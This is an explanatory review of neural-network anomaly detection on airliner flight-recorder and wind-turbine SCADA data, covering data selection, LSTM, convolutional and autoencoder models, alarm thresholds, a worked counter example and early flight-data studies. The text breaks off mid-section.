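# Neural-network anomaly detection in aircraft and wind-turbine operating data: the track record and the safety assurance problems

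## What do aircraft and wind turbines record, and what is an anomaly detector for?

Sensors on airliners and wind turbines log temperatures, pressures, speeds and control positions throughout operation. An anomaly detector is a program that reads such a log, scores how far the recorded behaviour departs from normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many recent detectors are neural networks, which are statistical models with many adjustable weights fitted to example data. Engineers usually train them on records of healthy operation, so they don't have to describe every fault in advance.

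Researchers have tested these detectors on data from pilots' landing approaches, aircraft valves and engines, and wind-turbine components. Most of the tests used simulated data or historical records, and few followed a detector in live service. This matters because the alarms are meant to inform decisions about whether to ground an aircraft, inspect a part or stop a turbine.

### Flight recorders

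An airliner has two kinds of recorder. The flight data recorder, or "black box", is a mandatory, crash-protected unit that investigators use to reconstruct accidents. The quick access recorder (QAR) stores a second, often fuller, stream of the same data for the airline's own use. Ground staff remove its memory card, or the aircraft sends the data wirelessly near the gate. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's handbook for airlines, *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), the crash-protected recorder holds 25 or 50 hours of data before overwriting it, and the QAR holds anything from 20 hours to more than 300.

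An aircraft parameter can be a continuous quantity, such as airspeed or engine temperature, or a discrete state, such as landing gear up or down. Aircraft record most parameters once a second, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some quick access recorders (QARs) store more than 2,000 parameters, at much higher rates than the crash recorder.

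Flights also share a fixed order of phases: taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing. This makes a one-hour flight comparable with a ten-hour one. *Pneuma* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public data set of 71,451 airline flights by Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s, uses this order to study the bleed air system. On most jets, this system takes compressed air from the engines and regulates its pressure and temperature for use elsewhere in the aircraft. The data set keeps between 9 and 21 of the thousands of recorded parameters and takes short windows of data around four phase transitions, from taxi to take-off through to the start of descent. Valves have to move at these transitions, so a sluggish one is more likely to show up in the data.

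Data from level cruise are less informative. *A Constant-Gain Equation-Error Framework for Airliner Aerodynamic Monitoring Using QAR Data* (2025) notes that routine flights lack the deliberate manoeuvres test pilots use to excite an aircraft's dynamics, and that sensor noise and coarse resolution further limit the information in the recordings. The UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, a guidance note to the operating rules, also warns that recorders do not capture everything the crew saw, and that a recorded value may come from a different source than the value shown on the cockpit instrument.

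### Turbine SCADA

A wind turbine's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system usually archives ten-minute averages of wind speed, power output, rotor speed, blade angles, and component and outside air temperatures. An aircraft recorder would store about 600 readings of a typical parameter in the same time. The turbine's ten-minute averages show a bearing warming over several weeks well enough, but a two-second jolt mostly disappears in them.

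The data turbines record also vary from site to site. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents data from 36 turbines on three wind farms, with 86 data columns per turbine at one farm, 257 at another and 957 at the third. The data include a ten-minute average for every sensor, and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation for some. A detector built for one farm's columns therefore can't be used on another's without being adapted.

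Turbines have no counterpart to the phases of a flight, because their operation depends on the wind. Analysts instead use status codes, which mark each ten-minute record as normal operation, idling, reduced output, service, fault or some other state. Gück and colleagues caution that two of their farms often logged a status only when it changed, so a brief communication error could leave the wrong code in place, and that the operator had filled missing readings with zeros. Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, had no event logs for their Vestas turbines and had to infer healthy operation from the measurements. After filtering, they kept on average 31% of each farm's data.

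### Exceedance detection

Airlines were analyzing flight records long before neural networks were available to them. They call this flight data monitoring, or flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the United States, where it is voluntary. The International Civil Aviation Organization made it a standard for air transport aircraft above 27 tonnes from January 2005.

The established technique is exceedance detection. Experts list the events they want to detect, such as a hard landing or a fast approach, and set a limit for each. Software then searches every flight for breaches. The FAA circular's example of a limit is a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Most working rules combine several conditions, such as flight mode and aircraft configuration. They may also differ between airports or grade a breach as low, medium or high. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents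 Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) describes a rule for excessive speed on landing. The rule compares airspeed with its target from one nautical mile before the aircraft passes 1,000 feet to one nautical mile after, so that a gust or a noisy reading does not count as a breach.

Analysts still have to check each breach and discard those with a legitimate cause. For example, an aircraft may stray far from the radio beam that marks the runway centreline because its crew is sidestepping to a parallel runway.

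The rules have the great advantage that anyone can read them, but they cover only what somebody thought to list. *A Survey of Flight Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Igenewari, Skaf and Jennions, explains that exceedance detection draws on expert knowledge and can therefore highlight only known risks. The rules do not flag a flight in which every parameter stays within its limit, even if nobody has seen that combination of values before.

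Operators can miss a pattern even in listed events. The UK CAA handbook describes a Boeing 767 that landed hard at Bristol. The operator had been tracking hard landings by airport, and Bristol's rate looked ordinary. But the operator had never split the figures by runway, so it missed an unusually high rate on runway 09 in its past data.

Regulators respond by asking airlines to keep revising the list of events. The Oman CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026), for example, still calls for a core set of events with exceedance detection and for periodic review of the thresholds. A learned detector would work alongside these rules to look for what they leave out.

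### Anomaly, fault and failure

An anomaly is a reading or pattern of readings that differs from most of the recorded data. A fault is a defect or degradation in a component, such as a leaking air duct or a sticking valve. A failure is the later loss of the component's function. Anomaly detectors are built in the hope that a fault will produce an anomaly well before it causes a failure.

*Recent Advances in Anomaly Detection Methods Applied to Aviation*, a survey, distinguishes three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single value far from all the rest. A contextual anomaly is an ordinary value that occurs in the wrong circumstances. For example, a gearbox temperature that is routine at full power would be odd in a light breeze. A collective anomaly is a run of readings that are unremarkable individually but strange together, such as a condition that persists for too long. A fixed limit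 on one sensor handles point anomalies well but the other two types badly.

An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous. A flight may be unusual because of the weather, an uncommon departure route or an airport that requires a steeper approach. Sharma and colleagues stress that methods that learn from unlabelled flight data find only statistical anomalies, and that an expert must then pick out the ones that matter for safety. Narrowing the definition of "unusual" shortens the expert's list, but as a Flight Safety Foundation article notes, it also raises the chance that a real problem is classed as normal.

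Conversely, some faults barely change the data. Lin and colleagues report that developing bleed-air faults appear as small shifts, late responses or disagreement between sensors, and rarely as a spike on one sensor. These signs partly overlap with the ordinary variation between flights. Even when the data do show something, an airline can see from them what happened but not why.

### What the alarm is for

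The least demanding use is review after the event. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes airlines that collect data whenever an aircraft returns to base and analyse them monthly. The paper's own method passes the outliers to safety experts. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, and a missed anomaly leaves the airline no worse off than before it had the detector.

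Maintenance planning is a more demanding use of a detector. An alarm might prompt an engineer to check a valve at the next overnight stop, or a wind-farm operator to bring forward a visit. The UK CAA guidance lists predicting engine failures as one use of flight data. Required inspections still go ahead on schedule, so they may find a fault that the detector misses.

That safeguard is lost when the detector replaces an inspection. The operator then treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the part is sound, and skips or postpones a check. Approval rules start to matter at this point, and a missed fault becomes much more serious than a false alarm.

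A detector's mistakes are hardest to correct when it sends live alerts to a flight crew or a turbine's controller. Equipment that analyses recorded data in flight already exists. An expert with a month to review an unusual flight has time to dismiss a false alarm, but a crew has perhaps a minute, and a turbine controller may act without any human judgement. A false alarm could then cause harm, for example by leading a crew to shut down a healthy engine.

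The consequences of an error also depend on the machine. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and the top category on the UK CAA's severity scale is an aircraft destroyed with multiple deaths, so an airline deciding whether to trust a detector that has raised no alarm is weighing money against lives. Wrongly holding an aircraft on the ground is expensive, but the loss is limited; Igenewari and colleagues cite a figure of at least $10,000 for each hour of delay. A turbine normally runs with nobody on board and can shut down safely in most circumstances. A needless stop loses electricity, a needless offshore visit takes a vessel and good weather, and a missed fault can turn a modest repair into a major replacement. Buchberg and Nielsen put operation and maintenance at a quarter of the lifetime cost of an onshore wind farm and a third of that of an offshore one. Turbines can hurt people, especially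 technicians, but for most alarms the operator is weighing only financial losses.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Two measures recur throughout the literature. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real faults that the detector catches. With TP for correct alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for missed faults:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

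Lowering the threshold generally raises recall at the expense of precision. The F-score folds the two into one number between 0 and 1:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) TP / [(1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP]

With β = 1, the usual choice, a missed fault and a false alarm count equally. Gück and colleagues set β = ½ for turbines, which makes one false alarm count as much as four missed faults, to penalise detectors that raise too many false alarms. That is defensible for a wind farm, but a detector that replaces an aircraft inspection should be penalised more for missed faults than for false alarms.

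Lead time is the interval between the first correct alarm and the failure. Unlike the previous two measures, it shows whether the alarm came early enough. Lin and colleagues treat the 100 flights before each documented fault as the warning period, and they judge that flagging 10 of them gives maintenance staff enough notice. Even a recall of 10% can therefore be useful when it is calculated over flights rather than faults. But it can also mislead, because a detector could reach 10% by flagging nearly every flight before one fault and none before several others.

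Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of flights or machines that really are faulty. Suppose an airline runs a detector over 10,000 flights, of which 10 have a developing fault. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning it flags one healthy flight in a hundred.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

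Engineers receive about 109 alarms, of which 9 are correct. Precision is about 8%, and the F-score with β = 1 is about 0.15. The detector classifies 99% of all flights correctly, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Test data seldom have a base rate this low. In *Pneuma*, 13,310 of the 71,451 flights fall in a warning period, nearly one in five. The same hypothetical detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 95% on these flights. In the turbine collection of Gück and colleagues, 44 of the 95 recorded periods lead up to a fault, a base rate of almost one half.

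## How does a neural network learn normal operation and raise an alarm?

Most detectors of this kind follow the three steps given in *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026): train an autoencoder on healthy data, compute its error on new data, and flag large errors as faults. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A network that predicts the next reading, or one temperature from other measurements, can be used instead. In each case, the network outputs the values expected of a healthy machine, and the difference between these and the measured values is the anomaly score. Engineers call such a network a normal-behaviour model.

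Before training the network, engineers must select data from healthy operation and put all the sensor readings on a common scale. After training, they set a threshold for the anomaly score and a rule for turning many flagged readings into one alarm.

### Selecting and scaling healthy data

Gück and colleagues, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IEE, select healthy turbine data mainly by status code, counting normal operation and idling as healthy and excluding reduced output, service visits, faults and states such as icing. They also drop readings that show almost no power despite enough wind to generate it, since the status code is then probably wrong. For one farm they had only a logbook of the dates on which faults began, so they excluded the 14 days before each fault and the three days after. The 14-day window is a guess about how long faults take to develop. If a bearing had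 been deteriorating for two months, about six weeks of its decline would have gone into the training data as healthy operation.

Each training record covers a full year, because a network trained only on summer data would probably flag normal winter data. Chesterman, Verstraeten and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of normal behavior modeling approaches for SCADA-based wind turbine condition monitoring*, warn that removing outliers to clean the record can also remove the abnormal values that a fault produced. Analysts often fill gaps by repeating the last known value or drawing a straight line between the values on either side, which works for short gaps but distorts the relations between sensors over long ones. According to the review, researchers often don't explain in their papers why they chose one technique over another.

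Flight data have no equivalent of a turbine's status code, so unusual flights can easily end up in the training set. In *Anomaly Detection in Aircraft Data Using Recurrent Neural Networks (RNN)*, Nanduri and Sherry simulated 500 approaches to San Francisco by a Boeing 777, 15 of them anomalous. They put 11 of the anomalous ones in the test set, which implies the other four stayed in the training set.

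Engineers also hold back some healthy data to check the network during training. Many turbine studies choose this data at random, as Gück and colleagues do with a quarter of their healthy data. But successive ten-minute readings are so alike that a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the held-back set. In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) split the data by time instead. They fit their model on up to 12,000 consecutive healthy readings, about 83 days' worth, and set the threshold on up to 6,000 later ones.

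Scaling stops sensors with large numbers from dominating the error. Without it, a 50-kilowatt change in power would count for far more than a 5-degree change in temperature. Nanduri and Sherry scale every variable to lie between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the training data and stay fixed afterwards. If engineers recomputed them on new data, a bearing that ran hot for a month would raise the baseline it is compared against.

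### Training

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights start as random numbers. Training software runs a batch of healthy examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

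Too many epochs can make a network memorise the noise in its training data. Gück and colleagues therefore train for at most 200 epochs, and stop sooner if the error on the held-back data does not fall for three epochs in a row.

### Recurrent networks: LSTM and GRU

A recurrent network reads a time series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Simple versions are hard to train on long series, because the correction to the weights shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this with a separate memory, c, and three gates that control it. At time t, with input x and previous output h:

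f<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>f</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>f</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>f</sub>)  (forget gate)

i<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>i</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>i</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)  (input gate)

o<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>o</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>o</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>o</sub>)  (output gate)

g<sub>t</sub> = tanh(W<sub>g</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>g</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>g</sub>)  (candidate memory)

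c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> ⊙ c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> ⊙ g<sub>t</sub>

h<sub>t</sub> = o<sub>t</sub> ⊙ tanh(c<sub>t</sub>)

W, U and b are the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to −1 to 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory and one near 0 erases it, while the input gate sets how much new information enters. When the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the memory barely changes over many steps.

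The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant. It merges the forget and input gates into one update gate, z, and has no separate memory:

z<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>z</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>z</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>z</sub>)

r<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>r</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>r</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>r</sub>)

g<sub>t</sub> = tanh(W<sub>g</sub> x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>g</sub>(r<sub>t</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub>) + b<sub>g</sub>)

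h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − z<sub>t</sub>) ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> ⊙ g<sub>t</sub>

The reset gate, r, sets how much of the past goes into the new candidate. A GRU needs three sets of weights where an LSTM of the same size needs four.

Nanduri and Sherry trained ten networks of each type to predict the next value of 21 flight variables, in most cases from the previous 60 time steps. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values. It can be calculated one step after the prediction, so the method could run during a flight. They treat a "relatively high" error as a sign of an anomaly but set no numerical threshold.

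A network that predicts one step ahead detects sudden changes better than slow ones. If a bearing warms by a hundredth of a degree per reading, the latest readings already include the warming, so each prediction will be almost right.

### Convolutional networks

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the time series. A filter of length K reading s sensors computes

y<sub>t</sub> = φ(b + Σ<sub>k=0…K−1</sub> Σ<sub>j=1…s</sub> w<sub>k,j</sub> x<sub>t−k,j</sub>)

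where φ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a filter of length two on one temperature sensor, with weight +1 on the current reading and −1 on the previous one. It outputs the size of any rise and gives zero for a steady temperature. Engineers don't choose these weights by hand; training finds them. The same weights apply at every position, so the filter responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in the window.

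A convolutional network detects patterns only within a fixed window of time. A filter of length five covers five ten-minute readings, and three stacked layers of such filters cover 13, or a little over two hours. Detecting slower patterns requires longer filters or more layers. Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder*, run filters of several lengths side by side and join the results to capture both brief and longer patterns. In their view, recurrent networks take a lot of computation to train on many flight parameters and may overlook short local patterns.

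### Autoencoders

"Recurrent" and "convolutional" describe a network's layers, whereas "autoencoder" describes its task, so an autoencoder can have layers of either type or plain ones. An encoder f compresses the input x into a short code z, and a decoder g rebuilds the input from it:

z = f(x),  x̂ = g(z)

For a window of s sensors over w time steps, the reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference:

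E = (1 / sw) Σ<sub>i=1…s</sub> Σ<sub>j=1…w</sub> (x<sub>i,j</sub> − x̂<sub>i,j</sub>)²

Training minimises this error on healthy data, and the same error later serves as the anomaly score. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026), which studies self-contained hydraulic actuators of a type that moves aircraft control surfaces, uses the mean absolute difference instead. That measure has the same physical units as the sensor reading and is less sensitive to occasional spikes.

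Compression works because the sensor readings on a healthy machine change together. More wind brings more power, a faster rotor and a warmer gearbox, so a few numbers can represent dozens of readings. Gück and colleagues compress each set of readings into 4 numbers at one wind farm, 15 at another and 20 at the third. A fault that heats a bearing without any increase in load breaks the usual relation, and such a short code can't represent the exception. The decoder then reconstructs a bearing temperature close to the healthy value, which differs greatly from the measured one.

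The length of the code therefore has to be chosen carefully. If it is too long, the network can copy almost any input, including faulty ones. The network also rebuilds healthy operation badly when the code is too short, so a small fault cannot be distinguished from the ordinary errors.

An autoencoder with plain layers treats each reading as a separate snapshot. The hydraulic-pump study reports that, in earlier research, recurrent autoencoders consistently did better than snapshot models on faults that develop gradually or appear as temporary drifts. The *Model overview* for Energy Fault Detector, software from the Fraunhofer group, lists both types. Some of its recurrent and convolutional models rebuild a whole window of readings, which helps to locate the fault in time, while others read the window but rebuild only its last reading.

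### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a range of possible codes. For each element j of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ<sub>j</sub> and a spread σ<sub>j</sub>. The software then draws a code at random from that range:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution

The decoder rebuilds the input from z. The loss has two parts:

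Loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> (μ<sub>j</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>² − 1 − log σ<sub>j</sub>²)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is larger when the decoder assigns the true input x a lower probability. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard normal distribution. For a single element, it is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and rises to 2 when μ is 2 and σ is still 1. An input with an unusual code therefore gets a penalty, which is scaled by β.

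This penalty matters most when the training data contain anomalies. Memarzadeh and colleagues tested it on the airspeed during the first minute of 31,000 airline take-offs, of which experts had identified 1,000 as anomalous. With β at 0.001, the network learned to rebuild the anomalous take-offs almost as well as the ordinary ones, so the errors for the two groups were similar. With β at 0.5, it learned only the common pattern, so the anomalous take-offs had noticeably larger errors. But on a benchmark of web-traffic data, 0.001 worked best because the normal patterns varied much more.

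So β needs tuning for each data set. Comparing settings by how well they detect anomalies requires labelled examples, which the method was meant to do without. In a fuller test on many flight parameters, Memarzadeh and colleagues also got about 25% higher precision and recall by training only on ordinary take-offs rather than on the mixture.

### Predicting one temperature

Many turbine studies use a simpler form, regression, in which the network predicts a single temperature from the weather and the load:

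T̂<sub>t</sub> = f(outside temperature, wind speed, power, rotor speed)

r<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub> − T̂<sub>t</sub>

T is the measured temperature, T̂ the predicted temperature and r the residual. Engineers choose which temperature to model based on the fault they want to detect, such as the generator bearing temperature for bearing failures. The function f can be an LSTM, but Chesterman and colleagues also list ordinary linear regression and decision-tree methods. They note that the simple statistical models need less data and computing power.

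The residual is in degrees and belongs to a named component. It also has a sign, so an engineer can ignore a bearing that runs cooler than predicted. An autoencoder's squared error has no sign, and it combines all the sensors unless someone breaks it down by sensor. But each component needs its own temperature model, and a fault that produces no heat doesn't change the residual. The pattern of residuals across several such models may also help to identify the fault. Chesterman (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a four-step system for turbine drivetrains that begins with models of component temperatures and is meant to end with a diagnosis.

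The choice of inputs can hide a fault. Gearbox oil, for example, warms along with a failing gearbox bearing, so a model that takes the oil temperature as an input may predict the high bearing temperature and raise no alarm. The bearing's own previous temperature is an even riskier input. Liu and colleagues included it in one set of models, which detected none of the faults in their final test. They suggest the models may have treated the deterioration as normal variation.

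### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed quantile of the scores on healthy data, such as the 98th percentile, which 98% of healthy readings stay below. It needs no labels, and the chosen quantile determines roughly how often a healthy machine will trigger a flag. A turbine produces 144 ten-minute readings a day, so a 98th-percentile threshold gives about three false flags a day. Liu and colleagues use the 99.5th percentile, which gives fewer than one. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* also allows a stricter threshold, the largest error on healthy data.

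*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study on turbofan engine data, uses the mean healthy error plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

τ = mean + λ × standard deviation, with λ = 2.5, for example

If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.6% of healthy readings would exceed this value. But reconstruction errors can't fall below zero and often have a long upper tail, so the true share may well be higher.

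Both rules control the rate of false flags only on data similar to the sample used to set them. Liu and colleagues point out that a threshold set on the training data will be too low, because the network has already adapted to those readings and will make larger errors on new ones. They therefore use a later block of healthy data, with a small correction from conformal prediction that did not change the alerts in their test. Scores can also shift as a machine or its surroundings change. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds were unreliable, so it starts from the 98th percentile and adjusts the threshold with extreme value theory, a statistical method for the tails of distributions.

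Engineers can tune the threshold on labels if they have them. For the largest farm in their benchmark, Gück and colleagues tried each error on the held-back data as a threshold and kept the one with the highest F-score, again with β = ½. They took the labels for this step from the status codes rather than from confirmed faults, so the chosen threshold is the one that best separates normal operation from periods of service, reduced output or shutdown. They say those periods are usually easy to detect. A threshold that suits them may therefore be too high for a fault in its early stages.

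For the other two farms, Gück and colleagues let the threshold vary with operating conditions. An autoencoder makes larger errors in some conditions than in others, for instance in rare weather of which it had few examples. A second, smaller network receives the same inputs as the autoencoder and learns to predict its reconstruction error on healthy data. The detector flags a reading when

E(x) > ε(x) + γ

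where E is the actual error, ε the error that the second network expects and γ a fixed margin. The margins were 0.344 at one farm and 0.234 at the other, in units of scaled error. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the second network expects an error of 0.3 in a steady breeze and 0.9 in a storm. With a margin of 0.234, an actual error of 0.8 would raise a flag in the breeze but not in the storm.

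An adaptive threshold can avoid false flags in difficult conditions without making the detector less sensitive in easy ones. But the second network also receives the readings from the faulty part. Because it was trained only on healthy data, its predictions for unfamiliar combinations of readings are uncertain, and a high prediction would raise the threshold just when it should stay low. The margin also needs tuning for each farm. Liu and colleagues tried a more transparent version, with a separate quantile for each of nine combinations of wind speed and power, but found no reliable improvement over a single threshold.

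### From flags to an alarm

Nobody would send a technician to a turbine for one flagged reading, especially when a healthy machine may produce several a day. Gück and colleagues therefore use a counter, which they call criticality. It starts at zero and changes with each ten-minute reading:

- If the turbine's status is normal and the detector flags the reading, the counter goes up by one.
- If the status is normal and there is no flag, it goes down by one, but never below zero.
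- If the status is abnormal, it stays where it is.

An alarm follows when the counter reaches 72, which takes 12 hours of unbroken flags. The counter does not change during abnormal periods because the operator already knows from the status code that something is going on. The preprint's pseudocode reverses this and, taken literally, would count only during abnormal periods. The preprint's text defines the status codes correctly, and Energy Fault Detector's *energy_fault_detector.utils.analysis* confirms that the counter rises for anomalies during normal operation.

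The counter climbs steadily only if the detector flags more than half of the readings. At 60%, the counter gains one point for every five readings on average and takes about 60 hours to reach 72. Three scattered flags a day never move it far from zero. But false flags usually come in clusters. A heatwave or a badly calibrated sensor can produce them for days on end, and the counter then rises just as it would for a fault.

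The counter can miss real faults in much the same way. If a worn bearing overheats only at full power, and the turbine runs at full power a third of the time, the count built up in each windy spell is lost in the next calm one unless a single spell lasts long enough to reach 72. Waiting twelve hours is also far too slow for a sudden failure, though the delay hardly matters for wear that takes weeks. Gück and colleagues found 72 the most suitable value for the 95 records in their benchmark, and recommend a lower one for shorter events. A landing approach is over in minutes, so an airline would need a different rule, such as counting flagged flights instead of flagged readings.

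The Fraunhofer software also offers a stricter way of grouping flags, which by default requires ten in a row, or 100 minutes of turbine data. One unflagged reading ends such a run but lowers the counter by only one point. The counter can therefore stay high long after a repair. From its default cap of 1,000, it takes more than six days of healthy readings to fall below 72.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A regression model predicts the temperature of a gearbox bearing from outside temperature, wind speed, power and rotor speed. On held-out healthy data, 99.5% of its residuals were below 4.0 °C, so the threshold is set at 4.0 °C. The counter starts at zero.

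| Time | Status | Measured (°C) | Predicted (°C) | Residual (°C) | Flag | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Normal | 66.1 | 64.8 | +1.3 | No | 0 |
| 08:10 | Normal | 69.4 | 65.0 | +4.4 | Yes | 1 |
| 08:20 | Normal | 70.2 | 65.3 | +4.9 | Yes | 2 |
| 08:30 | Normal | 68.6 | 65.1 | +3.5 | No | 1 |
| 08:40 | Normal | 70.9 | 65.6 | +5.3 | Yes | 2 |
| 08:50 | Reduced output | 67.0 | 60.9 | +6.1 | Yes | 2 |
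| 09:00 | Normal | 70.5 | 65.4 | +5.1 | Yes | 3 |

At 08:30 the bearing is still 3.5 °C warmer than predicted, but that is below the threshold, so the counter drops back to 1. The largest residual in the table, at 08:50, does not add to the counter because the turbine is running at reduced output.

If the detector flags every reading after 09:00 and the status stays normal, the counter gains another 69 points and reaches 72 at 20:30. If it flags four readings in five, the counter gains three points every 50 minutes and the alarm comes at about 04:00 the next day. The bearing temperature never exceeds 71 °C in the table, so a conventional limit of, say, 90 °C would have missed this contextual anomaly.

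## What have the networks found in records of how flights are flown?

A crew can fly a sound aircraft badly, for example by arriving at the runway too fast or too high, setting the flaps late, or continuing an unstable approach. These operational anomalies leave different traces in the data from component faults and need different tests. Researchers who look for them have mostly studied approach and landing. Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* that this phase takes up about 4% of a flight, but more than half of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft over the past two decades happened in it.

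### Planted anomalies in a simulator

Real flight data used to be hard to get. In 2016, a US archive held records of more than two million flights, but confidentiality rules kept outside researchers from using it. Nanduri and Sherry, who published their study that year, therefore generated their 500 approaches with the flight simulator X-Plane. They added 11 anomalies that earlier papers had described. The test set consisted of the 11 flights with anomalies and 11 normal ones.

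They compared their networks with Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection, a NASA method that *Detecting Anomalies in Multivariate Data Sets with Switching Sequences and Continuous Streams* presents as a way to search very large databases from commercial fleets. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two flights are. The NASA method combines two of them:

K(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) = η K<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) + (1 − η) K<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

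K<sub>d</sub> compares discrete states such as switch positions, K<sub>c</sub> compares continuous readings, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets. A one-class support vector machine then draws a boundary around most of the flights and treats any flight outside it as an anomaly. Another method, ClusterAD, samples every flight at the same points relative to an event such as touchdown, joins the samples into one list of numbers, and looks for flights that belong to no cluster of similar ones. According to Nanduri and Sherry, an earlier comparison of these two methods found 6 of 11 known anomalies.

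In their own test they ran the kernel method with three settings. Their twenty recurrent networks all gave similar results.

| Planted anomaly | Kernel settings that found it | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Very high airspeed | 3 of 3 | Found |
| High airspeed for a short time | 3 of 3 | Found |
| Automatic landing without full flaps | 3 of 3 | Found |
| Automatic landing on one autopilot | 3 of 3 | Found |
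| Too much energy (high, fast or both) | 1 of 3 | Found |
| Too little energy | 1 of 3 | Found |
| Influence of wind | 1 of 3 | Found |
| Flight director switched off and on | 0 of 3 | Found |
| Runway change, first case | 0 of 3 | Found |
| Runway change, second case | 0 of 3 | Missed |
| High pitch rate for a short time | 0 of 3 | Missed |

The abstract and the table give 9 of the 11 anomalies as detected. The conclusion counts 8 as "unambiguously" detected and a ninth as close to detection. Nanduri and Sherry set no numerical threshold, so whether the ninth counts is a matter of judgment. Neither method flagged any of the 11 normal flights, but 11 flights are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

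The networks did better than the kernel method, but the margin was smaller than it appears from the totals. No single kernel setting found more than 6 anomalies, but the three settings together found 7. The networks also found two that no kernel setting did: one runway change and the toggling of the flight director, the cockpit display that guides the pilots' steering. Nanduri and Sherry had argued that the older methods overlook short events because they compress the data first, and that they cannot detect an odd pitch rate when the data contain only the pitch angle. Recurrent networks were supposed to overcome both weaknesses. Yet the networks also missed the short spell of high pitch rate, which was an event of both kinds, while the kernel method found the short spell of high airspeed every time.

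Some researchers still depend on simulators. In *Rotorcraft takeoff analysis and classification to detect outlier operations* (2023), da Silva, Achour and colleagues trained LSTMs on helicopter take-offs that pilots had flown in a simulator. They had so few of these that they used them to generate additional synthetic take-offs.

### Real take-offs with a known signature

Records of real flights don't come with labels marking the anomalies, so someone has to add them before a network's results can be checked. In the take-off study of 2020, Memarzadeh and colleagues based the labels for their 31,000 flights on a drop in airspeed. An airline could write an exceedance rule to detect that event. The test therefore measured whether a network could find a known problem without using the labels, but not whether it would find an unknown one.

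The full version of the network used many flight variables besides airspeed. Experts sorted the variables into five groups, for roll, altitude, pitch, speed and yaw, and each group had its own encoder and decoder on either side of a shared code. Memarzadeh and colleagues compared this autoencoder with a clustering method, a one-class support vector machine and ADOPT, a recurrent network trained on labelled examples. They regarded ADOPT as an upper limit on how well a method without labels could perform.

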